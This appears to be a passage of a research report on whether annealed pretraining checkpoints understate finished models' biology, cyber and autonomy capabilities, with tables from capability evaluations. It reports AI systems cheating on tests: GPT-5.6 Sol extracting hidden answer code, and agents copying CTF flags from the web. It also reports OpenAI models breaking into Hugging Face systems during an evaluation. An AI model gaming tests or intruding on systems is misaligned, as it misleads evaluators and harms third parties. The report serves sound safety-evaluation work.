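| Anneal data unlike the main run's | Several points in either direction | A few points in either direction | Small, unless it contains agent transcripts |
| Likely result | Close to zero late in the run, with either sign possible | Understated | Heavily understated |

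On recall tests, a branch cut late in the run and annealed on data similar to the finished model's will probably score within 5 points of the finished model. Confidence in this estimate is only about 65%, because the before-and-after scores come from two small models and long reasoning could add more points. Recall is the only kind of biology test where overstatement is a realistic worry. The branch's score could easily be too high if the anneal data contains the test questions or is much richer in biology than anything the finished model will see.

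There is about an 80% chance that the branch understates the finished model's ability to troubleshoot. The main doubt is that anneal data full of worked reasoning might supply most of the post-training gain early. For long tasks, the chance is about 95%, because the branch lacks the basic skills needed to attempt them. A developer who sees a high recall score and a near-zero agentic score from the same branch shouldn't average the two, because the low score provides almost no evidence about what the finished model will do.

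### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could run the combinations missing from *Deep Ignorance* by annealing the unfiltered checkpoint on filtered data and the strictly filtered checkpoint on unfiltered data. This would take little compute, because the team released its checkpoints from before the anneal. The original runs took about 15,600 GPU-hours each for 550 billion tokens, so each new anneal of 50 billion tokens would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours. Repeating each one with several random seeds would still take less compute than a single full run.

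In existing results, the robust WMDP-Bio score is 43.0 when the main run and the anneal both use unfiltered data, and 35.4 when both use filtered data. If a model with a filtered main run and an unfiltered anneal scored near 43, the anneal alone could supply almost all of the measured knowledge, and recall scores from branches annealed on rich data would deserve little trust. If it scored near 35, the main run would matter most, and a mismatch in the anneal data would be a minor problem.

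Models of this size would do too badly on troubleshooting and agentic tests for their scores to be informative, so a frontier developer would have to run the rest of the experiment. The developer would take several late branches from one run and test them on all three kinds of evaluation, then give each branch the full post-training without refusal training and test it again. The split described here would be confirmed if recall scores changed by less than 5 points and long-task scores by more than 20. If recall scores also rose by 10 points or more, developers would have to treat even a branch's recall scores as too low.

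## Cybersecurity evaluations

On most cyber evaluations, a branch probably understates what the finished model will be able to do. The tests that matter most give the model a computer and a goal, and a branch hasn't been trained to work that way. Overstatement is a realistic worry mainly on older public challenges, whose published solutions can end up in the anneal data.

Cyber tests have become harder as models have improved. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, started with questions in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, and now also runs simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. A good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded every time on short challenges in simulated network attacks, but in only 59% of attempts at long scenarios. Both sets of tests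 came from Irregular, a security lab that tests models for developers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that success on individual steps doesn't reliably predict success on a full attack.

### What each stage of training adds

No published study appears to compare the cyber scores of branches annealed with and without extra code, so the effect has to be inferred from programming tests. In the Olmo 3 microanneals, training on examples of mathematical and programming reasoning more than doubled HumanEval scores. Code-heavy anneal data should therefore help a branch read programs and write short scripts, which is much of the work in a single challenge. It should help less on a simulated network, where the model also has to keep track of what it has found and decide what to try next.

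Agent transcripts are probably an exception. 801-30B, whose pretraining data included them, needed far less fine-tuning than Qwen3-30B before it could solve real software problems. A branch annealed on agent transcripts should come much closer to the finished model's performance on cyber tasks.

A small amount of SFT can be enough for a narrow cyber task. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 recorded attempts at one type of security task on Linux. The best version succeeded in 73.2% of 500 runs on new tasks of the same type. This result matters for the misuser target because a thief could afford fine-tuning on that scale, but it doesn't show that the model could handle other types of attack.

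Developers use much more post-training when they want a general agent. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports more than 290 billion tokens of SFT for a model that works through a command line, compared with 210 billion in each of the LLM-jp-4 branches. The team then ran RL in several agent scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, so that the model would not depend on any one of them. A tester who trains a branch on a few thousand examples of tool use will recover some of a general agent's ability, but probably not most of it.

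RL suits cybersecurity because a program can check whether the model has found the right flag. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), the share of challenges that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved during training rose from 10% to 30%. The model quickly earned the other rewards, because the prompt already directed it towards proper tool calls, but its success at the challenges rose gradually over the whole run. When trained without hints, the model answered more consistently across eight attempts than when trained with them, but was slightly less likely to find a correct answer at least once.

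RL has a different effect on knowledge questions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares one security model, already trained with SFT, before and after RL on a mixture of cybersecurity, mathematics and instruction-following examples.

| Test | Change after RL (points) |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Security (general security knowledge) | −2.4 |
| SecEval (general security knowledge) | +0.5 |
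| CTIBench-RCM (naming the weakness behind a reported flaw) | +5.8 |
| CTIBench-ATE (identifying the techniques used in an attack) | +9.7 |

RL hardly changed what the model knew, but made it better at analyzing a case. The same pattern appeared in biology, where post-training changed recall scores by only a few points. The comparison leaves out the step from base model to SFT, which could raise scores more, especially if the base model can't answer in the expected format.

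Further RL barely changed gpt-oss's cyber scores, but that model had already been trained extensively as an agent. An annealed branch is more like the small Llama model in how much agent training it has had, or has had even less.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic's results show that two cyber skills can improve at very different rates. The table uses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 to compare three of its 2026 models on two tests. In the first, the model looks for flaws in open-source software and tries to build on them. In the second, it starts from known crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine.

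| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Reached the top exploit grade in that software | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Gained at least partial control in the Firefox test | 87.2% | 90.0% | At least 98.0% |
| Built a full exploit in the Firefox test | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

All three models find flaws about equally often, but the Mythos models are far better at turning them into working exploits. The difference between 4 and 17 top grades probably isn't chance, though the difference between 13 and 17 could easily be. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 gained partial control nearly as often as Mythos 5, but in about a third of all trials it got that far but failed to finish.

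The previous jump between generations was similar. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 0.83 at reproducing known flaws from a description, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Exploitation improved much more. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks within two hours, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

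A developer should be careful about reusing a correction measured on an older model. Even if branches from two runs find flaws equally often, the finished models might differ tenfold in how many of those flaws they can exploit. A branch that almost never completes an exploit would give little warning of this difference, because a score that counts only complete exploits is zero until the model can do every part of the task.

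Partial credit helps with this problem. ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, awards up to 16 points for progress on each flaw. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further. But a branch might fail to trigger a flaw because it can't operate the tools, so testers would still need to read its attempts.

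### Whether developers trained the skill directly

A developer can use a branch's ordinary coding scores as an early warning of cyber skill if that skill follows from general coding ability. But if the skill comes mainly from RL on security tasks, the branch may show no sign of it.

Anthropic's statements about two of its models support the first explanation. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model as general-purpose, with no specific cyber training, and says its cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains". It gives a similar account of Sonnet 5.

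The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) speculates that most of Mythos Preview's improvement came from RL and that it was probably the first model to receive serious RL training on cyberattacks and defense. This is a guess from outside Anthropic, but the comparison with Opus 5 offers some support. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5 on offensive tasks, and Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is much worse at exploiting them.

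The gap may also exist because Opus 5, a cheaper model than Mythos 5, is weaker in general and might fail at the hardest part of any long technical task. ITPro also quotes Anthropic as saying that it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Opus 4.7. When a developer does this after pretraining, a branch could overstate the released model's cyber skill, though someone who stole the branch could train it to improve that skill.

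General coding ability is probably enough to find many flaws, while exploiting them probably takes a stronger model, more targeted training, or both. The dispute matters less for a branch than it first seems, because general coding ability in a finished model also depends heavily on RL, so the branch lacks much of it either way. The branch does have whatever part of the improvement comes from better pretraining.

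### What developers have seen before release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

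On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause came before OpenAI concluded, by September 1, that Astra was Critical. It followed an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The pause covered some of Astra's training. The larger runs that OpenAI held back for longer were for future versions of Astra, and it restarted the large paused run on August 28.

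OpenAI has not published how much RL Astra had received by August 7, but it was probably most of the RL that went into the released version. The August evaluations tested Astra as a coding and cyber agent, and monitors read its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's models learn to produce through RL. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had announced five days earlier that Astra had solved 10 long-running mathematics problems. OpenAI then released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. Some training continued, including work on refusing harmful cyber requests.

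The hazard was visible before training was complete, but by then the model could already reason at length and use tools. The case provides no evidence that an annealed branch would have revealed it months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes Astra's abilities to combined advances in pretraining, RL and alignment, but does not specify how much each contributed.

Anthropic had slightly more notice with Mythos Preview. The company saw signs of very strong general capabilities early in training and gave staff a first version on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. An early snapshot was the first model to complete one of an outside tester's simulated networks from beginning to end. The snapshot also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed on a third simulation, of an industrial control environment.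 Like Astra in August, the model was well past pretraining.

Scores on long tasks can keep changing even at this late stage. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in a retest the next month, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the second of AISI's two simulated networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The outside testers of the early snapshot found that a larger token budget can also raise such scores. Still, if one version of a model can sometimes complete a simulation that an earlier version could not, a score of zero from an annealed branch is very weak evidence about the finished model.

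### Published solutions

Contestants often publish write-ups of capture-the-flag challenges after a competition ends. A branch annealed on data rich in code and tutorials could learn the solutions from them. A flag is usually a short fixed string, so a model can memorize it as easily as the answer to a multiple-choice question.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) provides the best evidence that contamination matters. It tested three models in two agent scaffolds on challenges from 2017 to 2023 and then in five live competitions, where nobody had published a solution yet. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. If the two sets were equally difficult, contamination would account for more than half of the score on the old challenges, but the live challenges may have been harder.

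The researchers also told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about the challenge. Each model had up to three attempts at each of 180 challenges, and their combined total fell from 49 solved to 35, out of a possible 360. This is weaker evidence, because the drop could be chance, and an instruction to rely only on reasoning might also discourage a model from using ordinary security knowledge.

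Looking up an answer during the test is a separate problem from memorizing it in training. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and they counted 71 attempts at cheating, most of which involved copying a flag from a website. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* mistakenly describes these 71 cases as memorization, although the agent had found the answers online. Disconnecting the test from the internet prevents this, but it doesn't remove solutions from the training data.

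Contamination affects frontier models too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI believes exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination does not explain its lead. Given four attempts at each problem, Astra also solved 99.2% of reverse-engineering problems based on private software, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

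A branch could score higher than the finished model if leaks outweighed the missing post-training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a branch solves 5% of new challenges and the finished model solves 40%. For the branch to score higher on an old set, leaks would have to add over 35 points more to its score than to the finished model's. The entire gap between old and live challenges in *CTFusion* was 8 points. Leaks on that scale could put the branch ahead only if post-training added very little.

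*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that overall success rates can't show which solutions a model earned, and recommends examining the record of each attempt. This is practical for a branch, which will probably solve so few challenges that a person could read the record of every solution. Generating a new flag for each run, as ExploitGym does, also prevents a model from succeeding by memorizing the flag, although it could still remember the method.

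### The verdict for each kind of test

These estimates are for a branch cut late in pretraining and annealed on data similar to the main run's, but without agent transcripts. They compare the branch with a version of the finished model that doesn't refuse.

| Kind of test | Likely error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered at once | Within 5 points, with either sign possible | 65% |
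| Analysis questions that need reasoning | Understated | 80% |
| New single challenges | Understated | 90% |
| Old public challenges | Understated | 75% |
| Simulated networks | Heavily understated | 97% |

The missing post-training therefore has the largest effect overall. Confidence is lowest for knowledge questions because the before-and-after scores come from one small model that had already been through SFT. On old public challenges, both models could score so low that a few memorized flags determine the comparison. That could happen with a small model but is much less likely with frontier models, since finished ones now solve nearly everything in such sets. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from the public Cybench set, and it solved every challenge in all 10 attempts.

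On simulated networks, the branch would need to use tools reliably over many steps, where small errors compound. Agent transcripts in the anneal data would narrow the gap between the branch and finished models, but replacing the RL that finished models receive would take a great many transcripts. The branch's results fall even further below what a skilled misuser could get from the model. OpenAI describes its own results for Astra as a lower bound, because more fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability.

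A developer can make the branch's test result more useful by first giving the branch a small, fixed amount of SFT on harmless tool use. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) offers a possible design for SFT on security examples, in which Qwen3 models train only on successful attempts, with at most two from each challenge. The developer would then have to keep the training challenges separate from the test challenges.

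### The experiment that would separate the causes

A frontier developer could make four versions of one late branch. The first would get no further training, the second SFT on ordinary tool use, the third also RL on ordinary coding, and the fourth RL on security challenges as well. The developer would test all four, along with the finished model, on knowledge questions, challenges written after the data cutoff, and simulated networks scored by the number of steps completed.

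If the first version came within 5 points of the finished model on new challenges, the conclusion here would be wrong. If the third version did nearly as well as the fourth, general coding would explain most of the skill, and coding scores from a lightly trained branch could serve as a warning. If only the fourth version could build exploits, the developer would need to include security RL in its early tests. With 200 challenges, the standard error of a 50% score is about 3.5 points, so differences of 10 points or more would usually be clear.

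To measure contamination, the developer would anneal a second pair of branches, one on the usual mixture and the other on the same mixture without write-ups, and test both on old and new challenges. If the write-ups raised scores only on the old challenges, the gain would be memorization. A similar gain on the new challenges would mean that the branch trained with write-ups had learned security skills it could apply to problems it hadn't seen.

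OpenAI could answer part of the question without training a new model if it kept Astra's pretraining checkpoints. It could anneal several of them and run the August evaluations on each, with and without a little SFT. The results would show how early the warning could have come, or whether the evaluations would have found nothing before RL began.

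## Autonomy evaluations

An autonomy evaluation gives a model a goal and a computer and measures how much work it can finish without help. Developers run these tests because a model that works reliably for days could do harm without a person directing it, and because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. A branch almost certainly understates the finished model's capabilities on these tests, usually by a lot. The best argument against this is that developers have started to put agent transcripts into pretraining, which could give a branch skills that models otherwise get only from post-training.

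### Why small differences in reliability matter

If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps, raising $p$ from 98% to 99.5% has a large effect:

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13 \qquad 0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

A tester who looked only at single steps would see a difference of 1.5 points and would need more than 400 trials of each model to be fairly sure the difference wasn't due to chance.

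The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that the steps succeed or fail independently. Real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 96.1% on the other half. Its average is still 98%, but it now completes about 46% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. A developer therefore can't work out a branch's completion rate from its average accuracy per step.

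The calculation also assumes that every mistake is fatal. If the model notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)r$$

With $p$ at 98% and $r$ at 75%, $p'$ is 99.5%. So a model that learns to repair three out of four mistakes goes from completing 13% of its 100-step tasks to completing 61%, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. (This ignores the extra steps that repairs take.)

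An annealed branch is probably bad at recovering from its own mistakes. Most pretraining text shows finished work, such as a correct program, without the failed attempts that came before it. RL on long tasks gives a model practice at recovering, because an attempt is rewarded only if it ends well. No published study appears to have measured recovery separately in base models, so this is an inference.

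### How METR measures finished models

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a large set, mostly software tasks, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, recounts, it rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

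METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

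If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, the ratio would be $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8$, or about 3.1. The higher ratios suggest that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model, as in the example of clustered mistakes. They also mean that a model with a horizon of 12 hours is dependable only on tasks of about an hour.

Recovering from mistakes may matter even more outside these tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgment that very few of its tasks heavily penalize mistakes and that a program can score all of them. A branch that can't repair its mistakes would do even worse on real work where a single error has serious consequences.

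The final model's time horizon can be hard to measure too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon is anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A branch with a one-hour horizon would therefore understate the model's horizon by a factor of anywhere from about 11 to more than 270.

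METR's newest results, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, cover only public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

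METR has only limited measurements of base models. Its original time-horizon estimates included GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had little training beyond pretraining. In January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because running them would have required significant changes to the tool-calling scaffold. No current base model or annealed branch appears to have a published time horizon.

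### What base models score without help

Shorter agentic tests give some idea of the gap. Yu and colleagues ran six public base models on SWE-bench Verified, giving them only the task description. They also put three of the models through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 16.8 billion tokens from an internal corpus. The table compares the results with the scores of the released, post-trained versions.

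| Base model | Before SFT | After the same SFT | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | Not tested | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | Not tested | 79.0 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0 | Not tested | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.2 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0 | 28.5 | 38.8 |

The signed errors range from −38.8 to −80.6 points. These models had all completed pretraining, so a branch from the middle of a run would probably do no better. The ranking is misleading too, since the only base model to score above zero is from the Qwen3.5 family, which comes fourth after post-training. Yu and colleagues think Qwen3.5 was probably trained on more text formatted like agent work.

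A model that scores zero may still be able to program. When Yu and colleagues let base models take over a stronger model's successful attempt just before its decisive change, the best of them finished up to 83.7% of the tasks at least once in 32 tries. Much of what the base models lack is the ability to reach that point on their own, which requires calling tools correctly and keeping track of a long task.

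SFT supplies a lot of this quickly. In these three models, it brought the score to within 7 to 10 points of the released version, though the gap is uncertain because the released versions' scores can come from different scaffolds. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 took about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about 30,000 times fewer than the $10^{25}$ at which the European Code's safety duties begin. Someone who stole a branch could afford that, although they would also need good training data. A developer who reports a score of zero from an untuned branch therefore badly underestimates what a thief could do with it.

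### Agent transcripts in pretraining

The strongest evidence against a large understatement comes from 801-30B. *No Second Run* reports that the model's developers collected 260,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to public software projects, and used AI agents to turn about 220,000 of them into tasks with a working environment, instructions and tests. Small and medium-sized open models then attempted the tasks in nine scaffolds. The team kept 1.1 million of roughly 2 million attempts, averaging 91,000 tokens each. Transcripts from other sources brought the agentic data available for pretraining to 134 billion tokens.

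The model probably trained on much less than that. Transcripts made up 15% of the 200 billion tokens in the last stage of pretraining, or about 30 billion tokens. The learning rate also fell during that stage, so the stage closely resembles a cooldown on data enriched with transcripts.

After that, the model received only the light SFT that the team also used to measure headroom, with no RL and apparently no agent transcripts. The team then compared it with seven fully post-trained models of similar size. The table includes the three with the highest averages.

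| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | KernelBench (fast GPU programs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B, light SFT | 68.95 | 48.29 | 38.90 | 77.60 | 58.43 |
| Flint-40B | 72.80 | 53.01 | 33.91 | 41.20 | 50.23 |
| K2-Horizon-36B | 64.15 | 44.19 | 39.35 | 33.60 | 45.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.65 | 45.28 | 24.22 | 37.20 | 44.59 |

801-30B has the highest average of the eight models, but it comes first only on KernelBench. Without KernelBench, Flint leads by 53.2 to 52.0. Still, it's impressive that a model with so little post-training comes this close to fully post-trained models. If a developer annealed a branch on similar data and gave it similar SFT, the branch's score could be a useful early warning.

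However, the experiment can't show whether the lightly tuned model understates or overstates the fully trained model's capabilities, or by how much, because the team has not yet given 801-30B full post-training. If RL later raised its SWE-bench Pro score from 48 to 65, the lightly tuned model would still have understated the final score by 17 points. The team also didn't report agentic scores before SFT or train a version without the transcripts, so it's unclear how much the transcripts contributed to the result.

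### How much the transcripts add after SFT

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, from NVIDIA, provides the missing kind of comparison. The researchers gave two fully pretrained base models extra mid-training on documents of up to 256,000 tokens. The mixture was 41% pull requests with their discussions and code, 20% whole software repositories, 20% ordinary pretraining data and 10% agent transcripts. The rest was long documents, records of code changes and system logs. They then trained models with and without this mid-training on the same 100 billion tokens of SFT data.

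| Score after SFT | Lightning (30B), no mid-training | Lightning, 500 billion tokens | Super (120B), no mid-training | Super, 280 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 22.6 | 23.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
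| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | Not reported | Not reported | 11.7 | 15.7 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be chance. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the smaller model scored 59.7 on SWE-bench Verified with no mid-training, 60.5 with a mixture without the transcripts, and 63.5 with the full mixture. The transcripts therefore produced most of the gain, though they were a small share of the data.

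The learning rate stayed constant for both models during mid-training after a brief warmup, so this was not a cooldown. The comparison still shows how much of the benefit remains once SFT has taught both models to act as agents, which is mostly a few points. SFT alone raised Nemotron Super's score by 53 points in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Transcripts in the anneal data should therefore mainly give a branch part of the post-training gain early. The branch would then understate the finished model's capabilities by less, but would not score higher than the finished model.

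The effect of adding transcripts also depends on which tokens the model learns to predict. Ordinary pretraining covers every token, including tool output. When the NVIDIA researchers trained on transcripts this way, the model scored 27.5 on SWE-bench Verified after SFT, compared with 37.8 when they trained only on the agent's own turns. A developer who adds raw transcripts to a cooldown could therefore get a branch that performs worse after fine-tuning than the same data would allow.

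The smaller model's lead from mid-training remained after 20 steps of RL, which the researchers call too few to measure a gain from RL. During those steps, the mid-trained version broke the required format in 0.03% of attempts, compared with 0.34% for the version without mid-training. This could make later RL more efficient, because an attempt that breaks the format earns no reward, however good its reasoning is. If so, a branch annealed on transcripts may have more to gain from RL than one annealed without them, and its score could still be far below the finished model's.

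### Unfamiliar scaffolds, tools and tasks

A branch trained on agent transcripts might do well only on tasks like those in the transcripts. A developer who tested it on similar coding tasks would then overstate its general ability to act independently.

The gains from mid-training seem to mostly carry over when the scaffold changes. NVIDIA's researchers tested the smaller model in six scaffolds after full SFT, and mid-training raised its SWE-bench Verified score in all of them. Two of the six, Pi and Hermes, don't appear in the breakdown of an early version of the transcript collection, though the breakdown has an "unknown" category, so the model may still have seen them. Mid-training added 14.2 points in Pi and 6.7 in Hermes, compared with 11 to 19 in three scaffolds that do appear and 3.8 in OpenHands, where the model was already strongest. The coding tasks were the same in every scaffold,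 so the results provide little evidence about new kinds of work.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *MidTool*. They gave copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model different kinds of mid-training, then the same SFT on tool use. They tested the resulting models on function calls in BFCL, customer-service conversations in τ²-Bench, and tasks in MCP-Universe that use real online tools, such as those for maps and financial data.

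| Mid-training data | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Web pages, manuals and code | 42.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| The same, plus agent transcripts | 47.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Adding agent transcripts raised the score on function calls but lowered the scores on the two tests that are more like independent work. The full mixture, which also contained exercises that the researchers had generated from the manuals, web pages and code, improved all three scores. A developer who annealed a branch on transcripts alone and tested it only on function calls could easily think the branch had become a better agent in general.

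The scores are low enough that chance could explain part of this. On MCP-Universe, which gives partial credit, the model with no mid-training fully solved about 3 of 179 tasks, judging by the pass rates, while the one with added transcripts solved about 2 and the one with the full mixture about 9. Every model scored zero on the web-search tasks, including Alibaba's own post-trained versions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models probably need separate training data for searches that take many rounds of evidence gathering.

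Finished models can have the same weakness. *Toolcompass* (2026) reports that after RL with GRPO on a fixed set of tools, a model represents tool calls mainly by application rather than by what they do, which gives it little basis for using new tools. Scores on familiar tools may therefore overstate how widely both the branch and the finished model can act. This error partly cancels when a developer uses the branch's score to forecast the finished model's score on the same test, but not when the developer uses a test with familiar tools to judge autonomy in general.

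### Automated AI research

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent 10 business days testing whether the model could dramatically accelerate AI research. One of the five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

In an earlier experiment on the same competition, METR gave each of six finished models up to $10,000 per run. Human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% improvement in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. An annealed branch would almost certainly make no progress either, so a developer couldn't use its score to predict whether the finished model would resemble GPT-5 or Opus 4.8.

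Research also depends on choosing good questions. Newsroom America reports that, as part of the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. If both the branch and the finished model fail completely, the signed error is zero, but testers can't tell from this result when that will change. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. A branch could attempt this task, which needs no tools, and testers could compare the probabilities the branch gives to different ratings. This might show some progress in judgment before the branch can do any research on its own.

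### The verdict

Missing post-training causes by far the largest error. If a developer anneals a branch without agent transcripts and tests it without post-training, there is about a 98% chance that the result heavily understates the finished model's ability on long tasks. Most such branches will score close to zero.

Even with agent transcripts in the anneal data, an untuned branch has about a 95% chance of understating the finished model's capabilities. The closest evidence is Qwen3.5, whose untuned version apparently had some exposure to agent formats but scored 49 points below the released version. If the developer also runs SFT on the branch, the gap on coding tasks could shrink to 5 to 20 points. The chance of understatement would still be about 85%, because finished models also receive RL on long tasks. These estimates are most likely to be wrong if the branch's anneal data includes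 far more agent transcripts than the finished model will ever train on.

It's also about 75% likely that training on transcripts raises a branch's score more on tasks that resemble the transcripts than on tasks with unfamiliar tools. Confidence is lower here because the best evidence comes from a small model that solved only a handful of tasks. Developers should report scores for the two kinds of tasks separately.

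### The experiment that would decide it

The 801-30B team could run much of the decisive experiment if it has kept the checkpoint from before the final stage. It would repeat that stage with ordinary code in place of the transcripts, which would take 200 billion tokens, less than 2% of the original run. The team would then test the original and retrained models before SFT, after the same SFT, and after full post-training that includes RL on long tasks.

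The tests would need to cover coding tasks like those in the transcripts, the same tasks in a new scaffold, and different tasks with unfamiliar tools. The tasks should take humans from a few minutes to several days, so that researchers can estimate a time horizon for each version. To measure recovery, researchers could replay recorded attempts up to a mistake and count how often each version corrects it.

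If the version with transcripts came within 10 points of its finished successor before any SFT, the understatement would be much smaller than the current evidence suggests. If it needed SFT to come that close, developers should include a standard round of SFT in every autonomy test of a branch. A gain of 20 points on familiar coding tasks but less than 5 points on tasks with unfamiliar tools would confirm that transcripts can make a branch look more autonomous than it is.
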